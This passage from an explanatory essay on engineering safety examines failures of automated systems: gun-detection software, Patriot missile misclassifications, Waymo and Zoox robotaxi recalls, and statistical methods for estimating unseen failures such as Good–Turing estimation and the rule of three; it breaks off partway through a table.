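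Omnilert has also faced a lawsuit over a miss. Its software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed another student. The Post, citing CNN, says the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. A lower threshold helps only if the image contains some sign of a gun, so at Antioch it might have caused more false alarms without preventing the miss.

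### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The American Patriot air-defence system has also made both kinds of error, with much less time for review. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and calculates how to intercept them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Later in the invasion, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

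Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a British inquiry blamed the loss of the Tornado on several factors, including Patriot's criteria for classifying targets. A radar can measure an object's speed, height and course, but not its purpose. A jet descending quickly towards a battery can therefore look much like an incoming missile.

A separate system should have prevented the mistake. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query to identify themselves as friendly, but the Patriot battery received no answer from the Tornado. The lack of an answer is weak evidence that an object is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a faulty transponder would reply. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through another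 battery and had less information about the aircraft around them.

The base rate of missile attacks was very low. Brookings cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights. If every flight had passed a Patriot battery, misclassifying one in 4,500 as a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were attacks. Most flights probably passed no battery, but the comparison shows how accurate the classification had to be.

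In a paper quoted by Breaking Defense, John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, wrote that much of Patriot's software came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost any object that Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and missing one could have killed millions of people. Both facts justified a low threshold for firing. Over Iraq, friendly aircraft were common and a missed missile was far less destructive, but the software was still biased towards shooting, which neither the operators nor Army leaders understood.

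Accounts differ on how much the operators decided. Breaking Defense writes that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was shot down and would fire unless a person intervened, while Brookings says the crew fired on the computer's recommendation. Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", and in either account people had little time to question the classification.

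After the Tornado's loss, the Army tried to give operators more control by keeping the computers in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning to prepare to fire. According to Breaking Defense, this reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired them automatically and shot down the F/A-18. Brookings, citing a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, says instead that an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire. The operators didn't understand that the order would fire the missiles if the first account is right, while the second implies that an operator approved the launch without checking properly.

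Better training would have helped in both versions, but the equipment also made the operators' job harder. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, quotes Hawley's complaint about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

The same study describes how a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the 1991 Gulf War. The battery failed because its timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Asking the crews how long they ran it would probably have revealed the mistake.

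The Army now requires operators to approve each shot at an aircraft or cruise missile. It still normally leaves Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, which may arrive too quickly for a person to respond. The approval rule therefore protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it correctly. It might not have saved the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

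### What a human reviewer can add

A person who checks an alarm works like a second sensor, so that person's errors also need to be independent of the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without properly checking it, makes them less independent. The Center for Naval Analyses found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

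At the rates in the table for two sensors, a reviewer who made independent errors would approve one false alarm in 10,000. If deference to the machine led the reviewer to approve one in ten, only about 9 percent of approved alarms would be real. Adding another reviewer would not help much if both deferred to the same score.

Human reviewers can catch some of a neural network's mistakes even without new information, because people interpret pictures differently. In the Baltimore school case, safety staff examined the footage that had triggered the software and correctly rejected the alert within two minutes. But the ZeroEyes reviewers, who also had pictures, made the same mistake as the software when they took a clarinet held like a rifle for a gun.

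These cases can't show how often reviewers succeed, because false alarms that end quietly seldom make the news. The number of alerts a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of skill. When almost every alert is false, someone who rejects all of them will nearly always be right but will miss every gun. To measure reviewers' judgment, an organisation has to check how they handle both real and false targets.

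Time pressure affects a reviewer's judgment. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who hears that seconds may be critical "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Taking over from a machine can be harder than reviewing an alarm, because the person also has to work out what has happened. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The surprised crew had to fly by hand and misunderstood the situation, and all 228 people aboard died. The autopilot's designers had relied on the crew to recover from a situation that the pilots were badly prepared for.

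Independent information can help more than another look at the same evidence. The Patriot crew might not have shot down the Tornado if they had had a direct link to headquarters and known more about friendly flights. In Florida, the officer who walked into the band room could see at once that the supposed rifle was a clarinet. Sending someone to look is not always safe, but a second camera or a call to a nearby teacher might show whether the threat is real before armed police arrive.

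A reviewer also needs the authority to cancel an alert, and other people have to know it has been cancelled. Baltimore County's safety staff had that authority, but their cancellation reached the principal's phone as one message among others. The inspector recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts and have them all use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. A stronger safeguard would be for the precinct to check an alert's current status with the safety department before sending officers.

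## Situations the driving rules did not cover: robotaxis at closed roads, police signals and smoke

Thresholds and human reviewers protect against detections that may be wrong. But a car can detect everything around it and still do the wrong thing, because many things on a road carry instructions. Cones across a freeway ramp mean the ramp is closed, and an officer's raised hand overrides a green light. Smoke over a street full of fire engines is a sign that drivers should keep out. Robotaxis in the United States had trouble with all of these in 2025 and 2026.

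Recall filings are the most useful public record of these failures. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can usually carry out a recall by updating their software. Its filings are brief and give the company's own view of what went wrong, but they are more reliable than news reports for dates and numbers of vehicles.

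### From cones to a closed lane

A car can avoid hitting traffic cones by detecting where they are, but to recognize a closed lane, its software must also use how they are arranged. A slanting line of cones across a lane closes it, even if the gaps between them are wide enough for a car. The same cones along the edge may only separate the lane from roadworks next to it.

The software then has to weigh the closure against other dangers. One common method gives each possible manoeuvre a cost and chooses the cheapest. For a lane that may be closed, the cost could be:

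cost of entering = probability that the lane is closed × penalty for entering a closed lane

Suppose a car on a freeway is approaching a hazard, and its software assigns a penalty of 8 to staying in its lane. The next lane has cones around it, and the software calculates a 60 percent chance that it is closed. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 10, the expected penalty for changing lanes is only 6, so the car drives between the cones. Better recognition might raise the probability to 95 percent and the expected penalty to 9.5, which would keep the car out. Doubling the closed-lane penalty would also keep it out, because the expected penalty would then be 12 even at the original probability.

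A roadside observer could not tell whether the car's recognition or its priorities were at fault. The test with the blindfolded driver can in principle separate the two. Perception failed if the software classified the lane as open, and the specification failed if the software detected a line of cones across the lane. Applying the test requires the software's internal records, which the NTSB obtained after the Tempe crash but which recall filings don't include.

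### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its cars to do this. The cars also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses.

The two rules came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop for the bus, or begin to, until its software calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

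Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued past a school bus. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the problem, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It filed the recall on 10 December.

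A wrong prediction triggered this failure, but the driving rules were also at fault. A competent driver who wrongly believed that the bus driver wanted to leave would still wait for the lights to stop flashing. The rule about priority vehicles existed before August without causing this behaviour, so engineers who tested it with the old prediction software might have found nothing wrong.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car and a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). In a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency said it was looking for similar incidents and trying to establish the scope of the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The Robot Report writes that five came after Waymo had assured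 the district that new software would solve the problem, and that in one case a student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. In its letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

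The recall may have been too narrow. It describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. A car that never began to stop, perhaps because another vehicle hid the bus's lights, would have failed for a different reason. The November 2025 update included other improvements around school buses, but its main correction would not have helped that car. Parents and police would count both failures as the same violation, so the number of violations can stay high even if the engineers fixed the problem they described.

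### Flooded lanes

Waymo's May 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles is a clear example of a car detecting a danger but not doing enough about it. On faster roads, a car that had detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross would sometimes slow down without stopping, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

This was mainly a specification failure, though perception contributed. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not its depth, so the software could determine only that the lane might be impassable. Stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions, so the designers had to decide how much uncertainty about the depth should make the car stop. They evidently set that threshold too high for faster roads.

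While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA says all the affected cars had these updates by 20 April. These changes narrow the operational design domain so that the cars encounter fewer floods, but they don't make the cars better at handling the floods they do encounter.

### Freeway closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area

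On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into roadworks. Five more cars in the city did the same on 19 April. The roadworks were planned, so accurate closure data could have kept the cars away even if they failed to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' information about closures and their response to them.

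On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. A rider wrote on social media that week that his car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" with police chasing it. SFist (2026) reports that other outlets connected his video to Waymo's decision to suspend freeway service, though the company named no specific incident. None of the 13 entries in April and May caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

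On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* describes these as every car with the company's fifth-generation driving system. In its original recall filing, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures but gave little detail.

The amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, describes the remedy in more detail. It reports that the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be in one. Waymo changed its procedures for planned roadworks and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume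 on 25 June, and the last driverless cars received the update by 29 June.

Both versions leave the form's cause field blank, but the description of the defect gives two possible causes: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. For Phoenix, Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. For the Bay Area, it gave both explanations without saying how many of the seven cars each one applied to.

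The cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones without a reported collision, so their software had probably detected the cones as objects to avoid. It may have failed to infer that the cones closed the lane, or it may have inferred this but given it too little weight. The remedy sensibly addressed both possibilities, but that makes it harder to tell from the filing which one mattered more.

### The closures of October and November

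Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

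Another Waymo car then tried to overtake a police roadblock called a traffic break. The California Highway Patrol sometimes uses these to clear a stretch of freeway, with a patrol car switching on its lights and weaving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car anyway.

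California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from its freeways in mid-November. A spokesperson said the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* reports that the department cited the traffic break and three construction-zone entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

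Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide on 18 November and filed two recalls the next day, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for how they behave at intersections where a person is directing traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

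The November recalls almost certainly covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, the number Rivers gives from the recall documents. News reports give different numbers, and The Machine Record found 3,871 in one early report. The June filing, which covered only the fifth generation, gave the same number, so the early report probably repeated it.

### Whether the June remedy should have prevented the November entries

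The table lists the closed-lane entries that Waymo reported, along with the most recent measure it had taken against them.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Latest measure before them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | None reported |
| 18 May | 7 | April measures for freeway closures |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | June software and procedures |
| 9 November | 3 | Update of 6 November |

The three cars of 9 November entered lanes that cones had closed for construction. Waymo designed the June remedy for that situation, so these entries show that the remedy was incomplete. Some of the eight earlier entries may have involved lanes closed for other reasons, such as a crash or a police operation. The November recall refers to closed lanes in general, which suggests that Waymo by then considered construction zones too narrow a category.

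The June remedy does not cover the traffic break. That software improved the robotaxi's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the robotaxi detected that it might be in a construction zone. A patrol car weaving across an ordinary freeway has no cones or signs around it. If the software worked as the filing describes, the robotaxi could have recognised the patrol car and its flashing lights and still not used the improved response.

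Wilkins also quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits it to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing, so it is probably Waymo's own account of the defect. Like the June description, it mentions both recognition and action but doesn't show how much each contributed to the fault.

Even if the June update worked well, some entries would probably have continued. Suppose cars meet 10,000 freeway closures in a month and wrongly enter ten of them. An update that prevents 80 percent of these errors would reduce the number to two. If the fleet later drove four times as far on freeways, the number would rise to eight. Waymo's fleet grew between the two recalls, though by much less than a factor of four. Judging the June remedy would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, as well as how many they entered.

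Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Robotaxis running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, such as misreading a set of cones, until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver may well avoid the previous driver's mistake. A rapid fleet-wide alert after the first entry is therefore especially valuable.

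### An officer hidden from view

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so presumably the officer had told the car to wait and it started moving once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

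The order to wait still applied after the officer disappeared from view. A human driver who sees a bus pass in front of a traffic officer remembers the last signal and waits for another. Software must be designed to keep following a signal that the car can no longer detect, because it might otherwise discard it. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

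The published description of the collision fits either a perception failure or a faulty rule. Waymo's software may have lost the order, leaving its record of the scene incomplete, or it may have kept the order but followed a rule that let the traffic light override it.

If a car obeyed every police order indefinitely, it would block the intersection if the officer who stopped it left while out of sight. Designers have to decide how long an order should last and what should cancel it. A reasonable rule might be for the car to wait until the officer reappears or other traffic is clearly obeying the lights again, and for a remote worker to help if neither happens.

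Hogan raises other cases that a simple rule wouldn't cover. A passer-by who isn't an officer may wave cars through a red light, or an officer may direct a robotaxi towards a freeway it isn't permitted to use. Even if the car detected the gesture perfectly in both cases, it would still have to determine who has authority to give the order and whether that authority extends to the car's operating limits.

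### Smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall in July 2026 after one of its cars entered a smoky fire scene on 20 June. Smoke is difficult to handle because it obstructs the sensors but is also evidence of what is happening.

Lidar pulses can bounce off smoke particles and produce a cluster of points in the air. A car that treated these points as solid would brake for exhaust, steam and fog, so designers often filter the points out. Filtering helps the car drive through steam from a manhole, but it can remove evidence that a building is on fire. A camera may still record the smoke, but the software must connect it with fire engines, hoses or people in protective clothing.

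The failure was in perception if the car's software filtered out the smoke or treated it as harmless haze and detected nothing else unusual, and in specification if the software identified a fire scene but had no rule to keep away from one. A driver who could see the street would not need to identify every object in the smoke to know to stop.

The car also has to stop in the right place. If it stops only when the smoke becomes thick, it may already be between the firefighters and a hydrant, so it needs to decide earlier, while the road immediately ahead still looks clear.

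### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Unlike the other cases, this was a situation the designers had anticipated. California drivers must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that its cars followed the same rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

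As a precaution, a car that reached a dark traffic signal sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to continue. Waymo said the power cut produced so many of these requests at once that staff fell behind, and cars waited in the street for answers.

A backlog can build within minutes. Suppose that 20 workers each handle two requests a minute, for a total of 40. In normal traffic the cars send 10 requests a minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 60 requests every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request would wait 15 minutes for a worker.

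The cars perceived the scene well enough to apply the rule, so the failure was in how the fallback was specified. Waymo had designed the confirmation procedure when its fleet was smaller, and it worked as long as requests arrived independently. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help, which also removes some of the protection that the human check provided.

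### Low crash rates and recurring failures

Waymo's record on crashes is much better than this list of recalls might suggest. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Such a figure compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

The method is easiest to examine in an earlier study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with police-reported crashes in the same areas. The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo supplied its own mileage.

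The researchers compared Waymo with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar types of road. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

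That is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate, but there are reasons to be cautious about applying it more widely. Waymo employees carried out the study, though outsiders can check the crash reports. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or speeding, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. The result also depends partly on how the researchers corrected the human injury figures for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

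The study also provides little evidence about freeway construction zones, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after the study period. Even a newer comparison that includes freeways would mostly reflect ordinary traffic, since closures account for few of the miles.

Waymo can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly, as it did with floods and freeways. This is good safety practice, but it leaves some of the hardest driving out of the company's mileage, while the human figures may still include people who drove in those conditions. A fair comparison would match the weather and the time of day as well as the road.

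More importantly, a crash rate counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases that led to its recall or in any of the 24 closed-lane entries, so none of these failures raises the rate. The collision at the officer's intersection could count, and so could one in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Santa Monica collision on 28 January, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. Even if both collisions count, they are two events in many millions of miles.

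Rare failures would barely change the average crash rate even if some did cause serious crashes. Suppose human drivers have 200 serious crashes per billion miles and robotaxis have 10, a reduction of 95 percent. Suppose also that robotaxis enter closed construction zones 100 times per billion miles, and that one entry in 100 seriously injures a worker. The robotaxi rate rises from 10 to 11, and the reduction is still 94.5 percent.

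Road workers would have good reason to object to that calculation. Fewer ordinary crashes benefit passengers and other road users across the city, but the added danger falls on people standing behind cones because they expect traffic to stay out. Children crossing in front of a school bus depend on drivers in the same way. A regulator can therefore accept that Waymo's cars are safer on average and still keep them off freeways until they stay out of closed lanes. To judge when they are ready, it would help to know how often the cars and human drivers each enter closed lanes per thousand closures they encounter.

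## How many contingencies there are, and how many remain unseen

Engineers fixed many of the failures described so far one at a time, after they happened. Whether that approach can make a system safe depends on how many failures are left. Engineers can try to count the possible situations in advance, or estimate from experience how often new ones still turn up. Counting gives enormous numbers that are a poor guide to risk. The estimates are more useful, but they assume the future will resemble the past.

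### Counting the combinations

Haug and colleagues count the situations their washing machine has to handle. It senses weight and dirtiness, with two readings for each, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. A third sensor with two readings, for light or heavy fabric, would double that to eight. With 20 such sensors there would be 2^20 combinations, or 1,048,576.

The machine's surroundings matter too. If the room can be cold, medium or hot, the original four combinations become 12. In general, if a system has |A| sensors with s possible readings each, and |E| environmental factors with t possible values each, then:

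number of contingencies = t^|E| × s^|A|

If all four quantities are five, there are already nearly 10 million contingencies.

Discovering a factor the designers left out adds one to |E|, which multiplies the count by t. If the designers of the 20-sensor machine had forgotten room temperature, adding it would triple their table from 1,048,576 rows to 3,145,728.

This formula is for a tightly coupled system, in which the right response depends on all the readings together. In a loosely coupled system, each sensor prompts its own action regardless of the others, so engineers can check the sensors one by one. Twenty sensors with two readings each then need only 40 checks. The count becomes:

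number of contingencies = s|A| × t^|E|

The number of sensors now multiplies the count instead of appearing as an exponent, but the environmental term hasn't changed. For 20 two-reading sensors and environmental factors with three values each, the two formulas give:

| Environmental factors | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 1 | 3,145,728 | 120 |
| 2 | 9,437,184 | 360 |
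| 10 | about 62 billion | about 2.4 million |

Each new factor triples both columns. Designers can separate one sensor from another, but they can't stop rain and darkness from arriving together.

Checking parts separately also works only if they don't affect each other, and Haug and colleagues accept that engineers still have to examine how the parts perform together. For example, Waymo's rules about stopping for school buses and not blocking them were each reasonable but conflicted.

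### Why a large count doesn't mean many failures

The number of possible combinations of sensor readings is a poor guide to how often a system fails. A simple traffic light that detects waiting vehicles has one sensor with two readings, so it has two contingencies by this count, but it still fails to detect bicycles. An image classifier usually works, even though it has more possible inputs than anyone could test.

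Haug and colleagues describe exponential growth as a worst case and expect most real systems to fall somewhere between tight and loose coupling. They also count the possible patterns of success and failure across the rows. The two-sensor washing machine has 2^4 = 16 patterns, and the design succeeds in every row in only one of them. For 20 sensors, the number of patterns has more than 315,000 digits. The count alone is not cause for alarm, because designers don't choose a pattern at random, and Haug and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are not equally likely.

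Their largest example, a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, undercounts the possible images. They treat each pixel as a sensor with 256 × 3 = 768 possible values, which gives 768^10,000 images, or about 10^28,854. But a pixel has a red, a green and a blue level at the same time, so it has 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 possible values, and the number of images is about 10^72,247. In effect, they used the loosely coupled formula for a tightly coupled sensor by adding the three channels instead of multiplying them. The correction hardly affects the argument, since nobody could test either number of images.

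No one would need to consider every one of these images, since almost all of them look like static. The paper concedes that its figure is overstated for this reason. In an interview for Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity*, Haug said that a designer who knows the field would concentrate on pictures the software is likely to receive, such as those of dogs and wolves.

Even among realistic inputs, many need the same response. Suppose that only weight and dirtiness affect how long the 20-sensor washing machine should run. Its 1,048,576 combinations of sensor readings then fall into four groups of 262,144, which need only four washing times. A learned classifier uses similar groupings. Making one pixel of a dog photograph slightly bluer does not change what it shows, so a network that has learned what dog pictures have in common can label many pictures it has never received.

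Generalising in this way can also spread a mistake. The classifier that used snow to identify wolves would mislabel an immense number of possible husky pictures. Each mislabelled picture could count as a separate failure, but the failures share one cause, and better training pictures might correct them all.

The count also depends on how finely one divides each reading. Recording the load in four weight bands instead of two doubles the number of contingencies without changing the machine. But coarse divisions can hide a danger. A table for the Oko satellites with one row for "sunlit cloud" would have combined ordinary clouds with the rare ones that may have acted as mirrors in 1983.

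Finally, a count gives every row equal weight, however rare or harmless it is. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the same is true of a diagram in ISO 21448, the car standard for failures that occur when no part is broken. The diagram divides driving scenarios into areas whose size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. To calculate the risk, engineers also need to know how likely the scenarios are and how much harm they would cause.

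### A list that nobody can finish

The formula can also give too small a number, because it includes only factors that somebody has listed. The computer scientist John McCarthy had run into this difficulty decades earlier. He wanted a program to store common-sense knowledge as sentences in formal logic and to deduce from them what to do. One sentence might say that a boat can carry people across a river. That isn't true if the boat leaks or has no oars, so the sentence needs exceptions, and somebody can always think of another. McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) gives the example of a passing hawk dropping dung onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

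No one can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed, and a rule that included even the known conditions would be too long to use. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

His proposed answer was a form of reasoning called circumscription. The program assumes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those implied by its facts. If no fact implies a leak, it concludes that the boat is usable. If it is later given the fact that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't permit this, because a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added.

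In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce". The dunce proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then proposes a helicopter. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. People solving a puzzle agree to ignore anything it doesn't mention, but at a real river they can only make a reasonable guess that there is no bridge or monster.

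The warning computer at Thule in effect made such a guess when it treated the rising moon as missiles, because its programmers had not accounted for the moon. Circumscription lets a program act on an incomplete list, but it would not have helped here because its conclusions depend on the facts it starts with, and it can't supply a missing one.

McCarthy objected to using probabilities to rule out unlikely events such as sea monsters. He argued that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider such possibilities, so they never list the outcomes to which they could assign probabilities. This is a good objection to giving the moon a probability before anyone has thought of it, but we can still estimate the chance that the next event will be something new without saying what it will be.

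### The chance that the next event is new

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed such an estimate while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Biologists face the same problem when they have trapped butterflies for two years and want to know how many new species another two years would bring. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of events seen

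Suppose test drivers take over from a self-driving car 1,000 times, and engineers find 120 causes that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next takeover will have a cause not yet seen is then about 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12 percent.

This works because 120 of the 1,000 takeovers had a cause that appears only once. Each of those causes would have been new to somebody who knew only the other 999 takeovers. If the next takeover comes from the same mix of causes, its cause should have about a 12% chance of being new.

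The estimate gives the combined probability of all the unseen causes, but not how many there are or how dangerous they are. The 12 percent could come from 1,200 causes that each account for one takeover in 10,000, or from 12,000 causes that are each ten times rarer.

The estimate depends heavily on how engineers sort the events. If they log white bags and blue bags as different causes, more causes will appear only once, and the estimate will rise. If they label everything "perception discrepancy", as some companies did in their reports to California, the estimate will fall to zero. The log can include only events that somebody noticed, so it misses cases where a car misread a scene without visible consequences.

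The events also need to be roughly independent. When seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026, they may have repeated one mistake at one place. Counting them as seven events would add seven to the total but nothing to the number of causes seen once, which would make new causes seem rarer than they are.

### How much a clean record is worth

For a serious failure, such as a fatal crash, engineers hope to have no events to sort. They can still use the distance driven to set an upper limit on how often the failure happens. If a failure has a constant rate of r per mile and each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

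chance of no failures = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A system that has driven n miles without a failure therefore has a failure rate below 3 ÷ n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The confidence figure means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a failure, not that the system is 95 percent likely to be safe.

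According to RAND, an American research organisation, people in the United States drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year around 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads. That is about one death every 92 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. The Waymo crash study published in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles. Even if nobody had died over that distance, Waymo could only have used the rule of three to exclude rates above one death per 19 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

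The same calculation appears in ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, which should brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the accepted rate is one needless stop per million miles, the system has to drive about 3 million miles without one. If it brakes needlessly after 2.9 million miles, it fails, and the engineers have to start a new test from zero, possibly after modifying the system. They can't extend the failed test until the numbers improve, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

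Unlike a table of combinations, a clean record covers causes that nobody has listed. A thousand safe boat crossings would be strong evidence that no hazard stops one boat in ten, including hazards nobody has thought of. Complying with ISO 21448 requires evidence of this kind because, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard involves judging whether the likelihood of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough.

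Like a detector's measured error rates, however, that evidence applies only to conditions like those of the test. A thousand cars that each drive a thousand miles on one dry day will cover a million miles without encountering ice. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the standard's calculation is valid only if the test routes adequately cover the situations the system will face, including the unknown ones. Mileage can't show this, so engineers have to argue for it separately.

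### Many rare surprises

A driving test can also reveal many failures and still leave most of the danger in place. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, explains why in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) by comparing two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles and then fix everything they found.

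| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between appearances of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
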